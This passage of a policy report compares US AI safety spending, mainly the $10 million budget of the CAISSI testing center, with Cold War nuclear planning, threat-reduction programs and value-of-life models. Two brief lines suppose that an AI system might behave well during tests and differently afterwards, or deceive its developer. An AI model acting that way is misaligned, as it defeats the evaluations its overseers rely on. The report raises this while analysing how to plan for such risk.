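Planners still have to decide how much of each capability to buy. The Pentagon keeps enough capacity to drop a brigade by parachute, but not a division, because it found few situations that would call for a larger drop and the extra capacity is expensive. To compare unlike programs, Davis suggests scoring each one against several goals. In his illustrative scorecard, performance in one class of wars counts for a third of the total and performance in another for a sixth. These weights partly substitute for probabilities, but each combines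 how likely a war is with how much it matters, so nobody can check them against events.

### Assured destruction

McNamara's reforms tried to make such choices more systematic. *How Much Is Enough?* (Enthoven and Smith, 1971) describes the Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System, which the Pentagon used to evaluate military needs and choose among alternatives. Before he went to work for McNamara, Alain Enthoven had criticized the older practice, which *Defense Planning and Organization* (Enthoven and Rowen, 1961) called the requirements approach. The military services stated how many aircraft and troops they needed, and considered cost mainly to check whether the request was affordable. In 1956 Senator Barry Goldwater had urged the Air Force to write down what it wanted and "let the money take care of itself". Enthoven and Rowen replied that no budget could make a country absolutely secure,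 so the question was how far to reduce its insecurity, given the other uses for the money.

For nuclear weapons, McNamara's answer was assured destruction, the ability to destroy Soviet society even after a surprise attack on the United States. According to the Office of the Historian, officials decided that this meant being able to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. The table shows what they expected retaliation to achieve. Its last two rows come from McNamara's statement to Congress in January 1968.

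| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% |

The first 100 warheads would destroy more than half of Soviet industry, but going from 400 to 800 would add only one percentage point. The number of additional deaths would also fall, from 37 million for the first 100 warheads to about 5.5 million for each 100 between 400 and 800. Enthoven and Smith concluded that returns diminished sharply beyond 200 warheads relative to the cost. The calculation would have given the same number of warheads if McNamara had thought war ten times more likely.

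The calculation also does not show how much the government valued an American life, because it counts the people a US attack would kill, not the people deterrence would protect. McNamara set the 20 to 25 percent standard by judgment, and the president and Congress accepted it. Diminishing returns could show that exceeding the standard was expensive, but could not show that this much destruction was necessary or sufficient to deter a war.

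McNamara's standard could also limit the budget, whether or not it described what deterrence required. His staff planned for bombers, land-based missiles and submarines each to be able to deliver 400 megatons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*. That allowed for the failure of any two, but was far less than the services wanted. William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's advisers, later called assured destruction "a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily". *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21*, a White House staff paper from the early 1960s, describes how McNamara tested the services' proposals against a well-executed Soviet surprise attack and found that the extra forces would destroy few additional targets.

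The military's own war plan was much more demanding. It required a 95 percent level of damage for the most important targets, according to a 1964 review obtained by the National Security Archive (2018). Suppose this means a 95 percent chance of destroying each target, and one weapon has a 70 percent chance. Two weapons then have a 91 percent chance and three have 97 percent, so the planner must assign three. The third adds only about 6 percentage points but costs as much as the first.

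McNamara still had to judge which threats were likely enough to plan for, though he did not state the threshold as a number. His 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* tested US forces against the Soviet forces he expected and against larger ones. The worst case it tested combined accurate multiple-warhead missiles with an extensive missile defense, which would together have raised Soviet spending on strategic forces by about 40 percent. He considered this unlikely but worth preparing for, and thought more extreme threats were too unlikely to justify further action.

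McNamara applied diminishing returns to shelters as well. In the same memorandum, he estimated that $800 million would add 50 million shelter spaces and save another 3 to 4 percent of the population. He judged a further $1 billion for special shelters unwarranted because it would save less than 1 percent. But if that billion would have saved half a percent, or about 1 million people, it would have cost only $1,000 for each life saved in an attack. At $140,000 per life, about a tenth of the value the Transportation Department uses today, converted to 1966 dollars, the shelters would have been worth their cost if the chance of an attack during their lifetime was at least 0.7 percent. Diminishing returns may be a reason to buy something else first, but they do not show that the next purchase is not worth its cost.

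### Why planners leave the odds out

One objection to using probabilities is that an opponent can respond to a defense in ways that change them. In Enthoven and Rowen's example, if the United States built radars that Soviet bombers could not jam, the Soviet Union could add decoys, arm the bombers with longer-range missiles, protect them better on the ground, or build more ballistic missiles instead. A probability of successful attack estimated before the radars were built would then no longer apply. McNamara estimated that a heavy missile defense would cost about $20 billion to develop and build, and that for about the same sum the Soviet Union could restore its ability to retaliate.

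In a related argument about deterrence, Davis says that the chance of a particular war may be low because the United States is prepared to fight it, so cutting the forces kept for that war might make it more likely. This is a good reason not to base a budget on the present probability alone. But the break-even formula uses the difference between the probability of war with the forces and without them. A planner who keeps the forces for Davis's reason already assumes that this difference is large enough to matter.

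Intentions can also change faster than forces. McNamara warned that the United States might not detect a Soviet multiple-warhead program until about three years before the missiles were deployed in significant numbers. New American missile submarines ordered in fiscal 1967 would not arrive until 1971 and 1972. A planner who waited to order them until an attack seemed likely could get them two years too late.

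Poor intelligence makes it even harder to use probabilities. Wohlstetter (1974) compared the defense secretary's published forecasts of Soviet deployments with what the Soviet Union later built. In 49 of 51 cases the actual number was above the middle of the forecast range, and in 42 it was above the top. Earlier errors had been overestimates, as with the large Soviet bomber force that never appeared. Enthoven recalled in an interview with WGBH that US strategy in the 1950s also assumed overwhelming Soviet superiority in land forces, which some people doubted even then.

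Planning for a larger threat than expected can protect against such errors. By late 1966 the Soviet Union was deploying hardened missiles faster than US intelligence had forecast a year earlier, according to the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966). The buildup had not exceeded the "higher than expected" case on which the United States had based its program, so the Pentagon did not have to start again.

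Planners also worry that a failure may be irreversible. A government that loses a nuclear war may have no chance to revise its estimate of the risk the next year, as it can when it underestimates road deaths.

Omitting probabilities also helps the services get funding. Enthoven and Rowen observed that a service could defend its request by presenting the whole program as necessary, which made any cut look like a threat to national security. If a service stated how much its last ten aircraft would add, Congress could see what to cut.

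### Maximin and minimax regret

Decision theorists have developed formal rules for choosing without probabilities. Maximin selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between an option's outcome and the best outcome any option could have achieved in the same circumstances.

Suppose a country can build a light defense for $100 billion, a heavy one for $400 billion, or none. An attack would do $1,000 billion of damage with no defense, $400 billion with the light one and $50 billion with the heavy one. The table gives total losses, including the cost of the defense, in billions of dollars.

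| Choice | Loss without an attack | Loss with an attack | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 550 |
| Light defense | 100 | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Heavy defense | 400 | 450 | 450 | 400 |

Maximin selects the heavy defense because its worst loss, $450 billion, is the smallest. Minimax regret selects the light defense because its largest regret is the smallest. That regret is the $100 billion spent on the light defense if no attack comes. If an attack does come, the regret is $50 billion, the extra loss compared with the heavy defense.

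If p is the probability of an attack, the expected losses are 1,000p with no defense, 100 + 400p with the light defense and 400 + 50p with the heavy one. Having no defense is best if p is below 1 in 6, and the heavy defense is best only if p is above 6 in 7. A planner using maximin chooses the heavy defense whatever the probability. Here this amounts to treating the attack as certain, because every option has higher losses if there is an attack.

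Minimax regret usually leads to less extreme choices, but those choices can depend on options nobody wants. Suppose a fourth option would lose $600 billion without an attack and $50 billion with one. Minimax regret would not select it, but adding it would raise the light defense's largest regret to $450 billion. The heavy defense's largest regret would still be $400 billion, so the rule would now select the heavy defense.

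### The case for using probabilities anyway

The best-known application of worst-case reasoning to counterterrorism is the one percent doctrine. In his 2006 book of that name, the journalist Ron Suskind reports that Vice President Dick Cheney learned in November 2001 of intelligence that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance of this, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

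Cost-benefit analysis can justify a very expensive response to a 1 percent chance of losing a city. But treating that threat as certain overstates its expected harm by a factor of 100 and removes any reason to respond more strongly to a threat that is 50 percent likely. It can also lead officials to neglect the dangers of the response. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of weapons programs that turned out not to exist.

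The political scientist John Mueller, whose views on deterrence came up earlier, and the engineer Mark Stewart have applied break-even analysis to counterterrorism. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they estimate that US domestic security spending had risen by about $75 billion a year since 2001. Suppose the increase stopped 45 percent of attacks that would otherwise succeed, and each attack would do $100 million of damage, like a car bomb in Times Square. The spending breaks even at

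$75 billion / (0.45 × $100 million) ≈ 1,667 attacks a year

or more than four a day. For attacks costing $200 billion, roughly their estimate for September 11, it would break even at one every 14 months.

Their 2008 study of aviation security shows more clearly how this method can guide a budget. They assumed that without new measures, an attack as deadly as September 11 would occur once a decade, killing an average of 300 people a year. Stronger cockpit doors cost $40 million a year and, by their estimate, prevented 50 of those deaths, or $800,000 per life. Air marshals cost $900 million a year and prevented an estimated five, or $180 million per life. The assumed effects are guesses, and marshals may deter attacks that they did not count. But the costs per life differ by a factor of more than 200, so only a very large underestimate of the marshals' effect would reverse the ranking.

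Numerical risk analysis can also go wrong. In its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), the National Research Council found that the department's methods for natural disasters were reasonable, but that none of its methods for terrorism were yet adequate to support its decisions. The department often calculated risk as threat times vulnerability times consequences, which can mislead when attackers choose their targets. If better guards cut an attack's chance of success at one airport from 50 to 10 percent, the calculated risk there falls by 80 percent. But if the attackers go to another airport instead, the total risk may hardly change. The council wanted the department to keep using risk analysis, but to improve it, document it and open it to outside review.

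*War and Chance* (2019), by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, presents some of the best evidence that people can make useful probability judgments about international politics. It draws on nearly 900,000 forecasts from a government-sponsored tournament. Replacing the forecasters' numbers with the broad verbal categories that intelligence agencies use made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters, so the precise numbers contained information that the categories left out.

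Friedman has also found that officials need practice estimating probabilities. In a 2025 study of almost 2,000 national security officials from NATO and partner countries, statements that participants considered 90 percent likely to be true were true only 58 percent of the time. Two minutes of training improved their judgments. Officials who never state a probability can't discover this kind of error. Wohlstetter could not have shown how far US forecasts had missed if the defense secretary hadn't published numerical ranges.

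The doubts raised earlier about forecasts of rare catastrophes still apply. But officials have to judge likelihood anyway, if only when they decide which scenarios are too far-fetched to plan for.

### Which reasons apply to AI

AI clearly involves deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on how to model the danger. The estimates of AI catastrophe given earlier differ by a factor of 20, and the systems that worry forecasters are changing quickly. Failure could also be irreversible, since people could not correct a mistake that killed everyone or permanently removed their control.

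The argument about opponents applies to some AI risks more than others. Criminals or hostile governments that misuse AI can choose their targets and respond to defenses, as terrorists do. A developer that makes a mistake in training is not trying to defeat a safety program, so accidents are more like the engineering risks that regulators already estimate. An AI system might learn to behave well during tests and differently afterwards, which would make the test results misleading in much the same way as poor intelligence about an enemy. But it is unclear what threat of retaliation would deter such a system, or whether it would have anything like the goals that deterrence relies on.

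Davis's reason for keeping forces against unlikely wars is much weaker when there is nobody to deter. The threat of retaliation can't explain a low estimated probability of accidental AI catastrophe. That probability could still depend on existing safety work, so a government would have to ask how the risk would change without that work.

Planning around capabilities may transfer better to AI. Governments can test what an AI system can do more easily than they can predict how people will use it or how it will behave in new circumstances. They can also test some systems directly with a developer's cooperation, while US intelligence had to infer Soviet capabilities from a distance. The lead-time argument is stronger for AI if dangerous capabilities can appear faster than governments can hire experts and build testing laboratories. That would justify preparing before anyone is sure of the danger,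 but it does not establish how large the laboratories should be.

### Where worst-case planning stops

Suppose a catastrophe would kill 100 million people, and each $10 billion a year spent on protection halves the remaining chance of it. If a life is valued at $10 million, another $10 billion a year is worth spending as long as it prevents at least 1,000 expected deaths a year. The table shows how much a planner should spend, depending on the yearly probability of the catastrophe without protection.

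| Yearly probability without protection | Last worthwhile level of spending |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $30 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $60 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $90 billion |
| Treated as certain | $160 billion |
| Cost and probability both ignored | No limit |

If each additional $10 billion halves the remaining risk, planners who ignore both cost and probability can always justify spending more. Planners who consider cost but treat the catastrophe as certain have a limit, though a very high one. That limit may be useless for the largest dangers. Eight billion lives valued at $14.2 million each come to about $114 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times the world's yearly output, so a planner who treated human extinction as certain could justify spending everything people produce.

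In this example, raising the probability a hundredfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, only triples the budget. This result depends on each increment of spending halving the risk, which may not be true for AI. But where returns diminish this quickly, planners can use even a very rough probability to decide when to stop spending.

McNamara stopped well short of what the services wanted because he set a standard, counted costs and dismissed some threats as too unlikely. Without such limits, the budget process has to determine where spending stops. Davis describes the final defense budget as always smaller than planners want and larger than people competing for the same federal money want, and says it rises and falls with a widely shared sense of threat. An AI safety budget set in proportion to the defense budget would therefore follow public fear of foreign enemies, regardless of how the danger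 from AI changed.

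## What governments spend on AI safety, beside defense research and threat reduction

Setting AI safety budgets by reference to defense requires knowing the current gap between them. The usual figure for US spending on AI safety is $10 million a year for one office, but published figures for that office run as high as $55 million. Other agencies, companies and charities also pay for this kind of work.

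### What counts as AI safety spending

AI safety spending clearly includes the cost of testing whether a new model could help someone make a nerve agent. MeriTalk reports that the administration is also requesting $46 billion through reconciliation for government-owned AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027, but that money would build AI systems, so it clearly isn't safety spending.

A lot of spending falls between AI safety, defense research and threat reduction. The military funds research on making AI reliable under attack, which might prevent a disaster but also improves weapons. Some spending lowers AI risk without appearing in any AI budget. For example, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) provides up to $6 million in fiscal 2027 for standards on screening orders of synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to build a biological weapon with or without help from AI.

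Even the offices with "safety" in their original names do other work too. The main US office also compares Chinese models with American ones, and its parent agency justifies a larger budget for it partly by saying the money would help spread American AI abroad. Such an office's full budget is therefore an upper limit on its safety spending.

### The American figure

That office is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice, so most budget documents use its previous name, CAISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

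The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISSI is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The statement that House and Senate negotiators issued with the fiscal 2026 law supports the $10 million figure. It provides "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science and "up to $10,000,000" for the center (quoted in Federal Budget IQ, *FY26 Appropriations*).

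The $55 million is therefore for all of NIST's AI work. The wording also makes it a minimum and the center's $10 million a maximum, so NIST could give the center less than that. Articles such as *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026) associate the $55 million with AI safety, although this one divides it into $10 million for the center and $45 million for other AI research.

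The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the center had $15 million for 2026. That includes the year's $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computer systems. The total is a fair estimate of what the center could spend in 2026, but Congress chose only the appropriation, and the loan's two years ended in September.

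| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Most that Congress allowed the center for fiscal 2026 |
| $11 million | NIST's own starting point for the center's 2027 budget |
| $15 million | 2026 appropriation plus half of the loan |
| $15 million | Most that the House committee would allow for 2027 |
| $28 million | The administration's request for 2027 |
| $55 million | Least that Congress set aside for all of NIST's AI work in 2026 |

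*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by NIST officials, reports the request. The Institute for Progress puts it at $27 million. The administration would raise the center's budget while cutting the rest of NIST, reducing laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

NIST would have to use part of the House committee's $15 million for grants on securing AI chips and verifying their location, so the increase is smaller than it looks. The committee also wants NIST to develop guidance on the security of open-source AI models within 180 days, but names no sum for the work. The committee's report provides up to $8 million, more than half of the center's maximum, to help certify emergency workers as drone pilots.

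The Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft in November. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81 billion for all the agencies in the bill and lists AI among the research fields to support. Neither chamber's proposal is law, and Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) reports that the Democratic senator likely to oversee appropriations next year would prefer to extend the current stopgap until the new Congress meets. The best current figure for CAISI is still $10 million.

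FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI's annual funding has been $10 million for three years in a row and that a pending bill would authorize $20 million a year. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 technical employees if none of it is spent on computers.

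### Other governments

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has by far the largest known budget of any government AI testing body. It has reported funding of £66 million a year, or about $88 million. The Associated Press's ratio of one to eight implies $80 million, which is roughly consistent given exchange rate movements.

Most other governments have announced a sum to cover several years or to set up an office. The table converts these sums into rough yearly figures in US dollars.

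| Body | Announced funding | Date | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, CAISSI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| United Kingdom, UK AISI | £66 million a year | 2025 | $88 million |
| European Union, AI Office | €46.5 million to set it up | 2024 | Not comparable |
| Canada, AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | 2024 | $7 million |
| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million over about five years | 2022 | $8 million |
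| Australia, AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | 2025 | $5 million, if spread over four years |

The five yearly figures total about $118 million, three-quarters of it from Britain. The Singapore figure is probably too high, because the center there worked on privacy and other kinds of digital trust before the government also made it the country's AI safety institute.

The EU AI Office's spending on safety is hard to separate from its other spending. The office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, including some on catastrophic risks, but it also promotes the use of AI in European industry, and only one of its units deals mainly with safety. A better indication of its safety spending than its total budget may be a contract of about €9 million, which it put out to tender in 2025, for technical help in assessing dangers such as chemical and biological weapons.

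Japan and South Korea run their AI safety institutes inside larger public research and technology agencies, and Japan's also draws on staff from several ministries. France set up a national institute in 2025 by linking existing bodies. Much of the cost in these countries is the salaries of people whom other agencies already employed, so announced budgets understate what they spend.

The US economy is nearly eight times as large as Britain's, so as a share of GDP, Britain spends nearly 70 times as much on its institute as the United States does. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does. That seems too high. UK AISI's £66 million is about 0.005 percent of British public spending of roughly £1.3 trillion, and the same share of the $7 trillion US federal budget is about $350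 million, which is still many times what the United States spends. The think tank presumably used a narrower measure of the British budget.

### Research grants and military research

Governments also pay outside researchers. The largest public program devoted to making AI systems follow human intentions is UK AISI's Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by early 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and several charities contribute part of that total in cash or computing. The fund covers several years, so counting all of it in one year's budget would overstate annual spending. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a separate £59 million program on AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safe behavior. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and the charity Open Philanthropy offered $20 million in 2023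 for research on the safety of machine-learning systems.

The Pentagon may spend more on AI assurance than all the civilian institutes together, but it publishes no total. Much of the research goes through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky technical projects and had a budget of about $4.1 billion in fiscal 2024. One of its programs developed defenses against inputs designed to fool an AI system, such as a sticker that makes a vehicle's camera misread a sign. Another, begun in 2024, looks for mathematical ways to predict when an AI system will work or fail. A third trains teams to attack the military's own AI systems to find their weaknesses.

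Some of this would help with the risks that worry AI safety researchers. If engineers could prove limits on what a model will do, the proof would be as useful for a chatbot as for a drone. But protecting a targeting system from stickers designed to fool it does little to stop a highly capable model from deceiving its developer. If AI assurance of all kinds took 5 percent of DARPA's budget, that would be about $200 million, twenty times CAISSI's appropriation. The 5 percent is only a guess, but even 1 percent would be four times the appropriation.

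### Threat reduction and what it achieved

Threat reduction is a closer parallel to AI safety than most of the defense budget, because its programs exist almost solely to prevent a catastrophe. The best-known is Cooperative Threat Reduction, which Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar started in 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. American officials worried that poorly paid guards might sell nuclear weapons or that new governments might lose track of them. Congress allowed the Pentagon to use up to $400 million of its existing funds, almost $950 million in 2025 dollars, to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The Pentagon paid contractors to cut up missiles and bombers, blow up silos, and install fences and alarms around storage sites, and American inspectors checked the work.

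By 2013 the program had helped to deactivate about 7,600 strategic nuclear warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles and 33 missile submarines. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons they inherited. The program had cost between $8 billion and $9 billion, or a little over $1 million for each warhead deactivated, though much of the money paid for other things, including the destruction of chemical weapons.

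That price is probably too low in one respect, because arms control treaties already obliged Russia to retire many of the warheads. Russia might have done so without help, though more slowly and with worse security in the meantime. Measuring the program's effect would require knowing what Russia would have done alone, which nobody can observe. Deactivating a warhead also means taking it off its missile, and Russia decided what to do with most of the warheads afterward.

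A single operation is easier to judge. In 1994 a US team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly guarded factory in Kazakhstan. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in this form as enough for one bomb, so the factory held material for more than 20 bombs. By most accounts, the United States paid Kazakhstan between $20 million and $30 million in cash and equipment. At $10 million per life, spending $30 million is justified if it prevents at least three expected deaths. If one bomb in a city would kill 270,000 people, the purchase met that standard if it lowered the chance of such an attack by at least 1 in 90,000 over all the years the uranium might otherwise have been at risk.

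The Energy Department now does most of this work. Its nonproliferation account, about $2.4 billion in fiscal 2025, pays to remove or dispose of weapons-usable material, convert research reactors to safer fuel, detect smuggling and respond to nuclear emergencies. The department says it has removed or confirmed the disposal of more than 7,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium outside the United States. At $10 million per life, the account would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of losing one city by about 1 in 1,100. That threshold is much harder to meet than the one for the Kazakhstan purchase, though the account also pays for research and emergency teams with other uses.

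The biggest threat reduction program barely appears in government budgets. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium, equivalent to about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as fuel for American power plants over the next 20 years. The electricity companies that bought the fuel paid most of the cost, so government spending greatly understates the program's importance.

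### The ratios

The table compares CAISSI's $10 million with the funding for these programs. The years differ because Congress and the agencies settle their budgets at different times, but a difference of a year or two matters little in comparisons this rough.

| Budget | Yearly sum | Multiple of CAISSI's |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Threat Reduction | $283 million, requested for fiscal 2026 | 28 |
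| IAEA regular budget, all member states | A little over €400 million, 2025 | About 50 |
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Roughly $2 billion | About 200 |
| Energy Department nonproliferation | $2.4 billion, fiscal 2025 | 240 |
| DARPA | $4.1 billion, fiscal 2024 | 410 |
| Golden Dome, Senate draft | $9.4 billion, fiscal 2027 | 940 |
| Pentagon's main bill, Senate draft | $1,072.7 billion, fiscal 2027 | 107,000 |

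The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, runs the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, and the agency's budget includes it. Military spending includes all the Pentagon programs.

Advocates like to quote the last ratio, which becomes 110,000 if the bill is rounded to $1.1 trillion. At that rate the Pentagon would spend CAISSI's yearly allocation in about five minutes. But the ratio compares a proposal for 2027 with an appropriation for 2026. The Institute for Progress uses $831 billion for the Pentagon in 2026, which gives a ratio of about 83,000. If Congress enacted the Senate's defense bill and gave CAISSI the full $28 million request, the ratio would fall to 38,000 without any change in the danger from AI or foreign armies.

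Comparing AI safety with threat reduction also shows how much of the gap has nothing to do with AI. Cooperative Threat Reduction and the Energy Department's nonproliferation work together cost about $2.7 billion a year. The Pentagon's main bill is about 400 times that, and the $2.7 billion is 270 times CAISSI's budget. The full ratio of 107,000 is the product of the two:

400 × 270 ≈ 107,000

The first factor reflects a preference for armed forces over direct prevention, even for nuclear weapons, a danger that Congress has taken seriously for decades. It also reflects all the other things armed forces do. Only the second factor measures the spending gap between AI and another catastrophic risk that the government tackles in a similar way. A gap of 270 is still very large, but an advocate who attributes all 107,000 to neglect of AI exaggerates that neglect by a factor of 400.

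The British figures give another check. Britain's defense budget for 2025–26 is about £62 billion, or some 940 times UK AISI's £66 million. Adding both countries' figures together gives about $1.16 trillion for defense and $98 million for the two testing bodies, a ratio of about 12,000. (Adding only the British institute, without the British armed forces, would make the gap look smaller than it is.)

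Counting other American spending narrows the gap further. Philanthropic funders gave perhaps $150 million to AI safety work in 2024, much of it from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Companies rarely disclose what they spend. If the leading developers together employed 1,000 people on safety, at $1 million each including computing, they would spend $1 billion a year. The table adds each source in turn. The figures for military assurance and company spending are assumptions, and the others are approximate.

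| What is counted | Yearly total | Defense bill as a multiple | Threat reduction as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million | 107,000 | 270 |
| All of NIST's AI work | $55 million | 19,500 | 49 |
| Plus military AI assurance, assumed $200 million | $255 million | 4,200 | 11 |
| Plus philanthropy | $405 million | 2,600 | 7 |
| Plus companies, assumed $1 billion | $1.4 billion | 760 | 2 |

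If companies spent $5 billion instead of $1 billion, AI safety would receive twice as much as threat reduction. A single donor could also sharply increase the total. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion to health research and protection against AI risks, without saying how it would divide the money or when it would spend it.

Which row to use depends on the question. Revealed valuation measures what a government chooses to pay, so it should exclude company and philanthropic money, and the relevant figure is somewhere in the first three rows. Deciding where the next public dollar would do most good requires counting everyone's spending. If private laboratories have already paid for the most useful experiments, another million from the government will achieve less than one would estimate from the first two columns.

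Private spending can't replace all public spending, though. The physicists who reviewed nuclear weapon safety in 1990 objected that the armed services chaired the groups reviewing their own weapons, and a developer that tests its own model has the same conflict of interest. Most of the $1.4 billion in the last row would go to people who work for the companies whose systems they are checking. The United States budgets $10 million for government testing that is independent of those companies.

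## What AI safety budget each yardstick would imply

The $10 million budget of CAISSI (formerly CAISI) is too small by a factor of about eight by one yardstick and more than 30,000 by another. Economists who apply regulators' dollar value of a life to AI have arrived at budgets of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and a budget proportional to defense spending would be similar or larger. The tasks the government has already given CAISSI would cost less than $100 million in total.

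### Values per life

Jones values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 per person. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, that comes to 5 to 10 percent of income every year. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and nobody knows how to do that. In August 2025, Jones said the argument is incomplete until one asks how effective the spending is.

To fill the gap, Jones models a typical person who divides income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period, ten years in the main case, a catastrophe may kill everyone. If r is the risk without any spending, f the fraction of it that money can remove, and e the share of that removable part eliminated by spending one full year's GDP, then after spending G years' worth of GDP

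remaining risk = r × [(1 − f) + f × (1 − e)^G]

Jones sets r at 1 percent and both f and e at one half. Spending a full year's GDP would then lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Nobody has measured f or e, so Jones also tries other values.

| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
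| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, such as an initial risk between 0 and 2 percent. In 65 percent of the runs the best budget was at least 1 percent of GDP a year, and in 33 percent it was zero. One percent of GDP is more than $310 billion, according to Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where Jones teaches. In a January 2025 draft, Jones called spending that much "optimal" in most scenarios, but by March said only that it "can be justified".

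Fewer than 2 percent of the runs recommended a budget above zero but below 1 percent of GDP, because in the formula the first billion dollars removes only slightly more risk than the hundredth. If the first billion isn't worth spending, none of the rest is either. Real programs usually begin with cheap measures that reduce more risk per dollar, so the runs that recommend zero are weak evidence against spending $84 million.

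A more serious problem with the main case is that the recommended spending exceeds what its own value of life justifies. US output per person is about $85,000 a year. Spending all of it for a year lowers each person's risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. The recommended 15.8 percent of GDP costs each person about $134,000 over ten years and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth $33,000. The discrepancy appears to come from mismatched units. Jones expresses the value of a life in years of consumption but measures spending against a ten-year period, so ten years of sacrifice count as one. With consistent units, the recommended spending is zero in the main case and probably in most of the random runs.

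A very large budget could still be worthwhile, because the effectiveness of the spending is an assumption. Spending $310 billion a year for a decade costs $3.1 trillion. To justify that at $10 million per life, the spending has to prevent 310,000 expected American deaths, which means lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points. Someone who thinks $3.1 trillion would cut a 1 percent risk by a tenth should support the budget. In Jones's main case, the same money removes a little over a third as much risk.

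Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic than Jones about how much risk money can reduce. They list measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and they expect these to lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That is about 23 times as much risk reduction per dollar as the $3.1 trillion in Jones's main case. A reduction of 0.1 points would save 181,500 American lives on average. Even if each life is valued at $7 million and discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, the total is $646 billion, which is more than the measures would cost.

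The weak point is again the assumed effect of the measures on the risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and to accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it.

AI is also only a small part of the package. The itemized costs come to about $320 billion, mostly for pandemics, with up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. That is $1 billion a year, less than a three-hundredth of the $310 billion that 1 percent of GDP would provide. The package could pass a cost-benefit test because of its vaccines even if the AI research achieved nothing. On the same cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would break even on its own if it lowered the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000.

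Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future generations out of their argument. Many people reject the view, held by some philosophers, that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. A government that accepted this view would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut Social Security and medical care to build sealed underground colonies or pay scientists not to work on dangerous technologies, and voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of extinction almost as much as a policy that counted future lives, and about 80 percent of the life-years their package saves would belong to Americans already alive. Leaving out future people therefore weakens their argument only slightly. It matters more in Jones's model,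 where counting one more generation nearly doubles the recommended budget.

### What the United States pays to stop asteroids

In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) asks whether governments spend anything like these sums on other extinction threats. She looks at asteroids, which resemble AI because a disaster could be local or end civilization, and because one country's defense protects everyone else.

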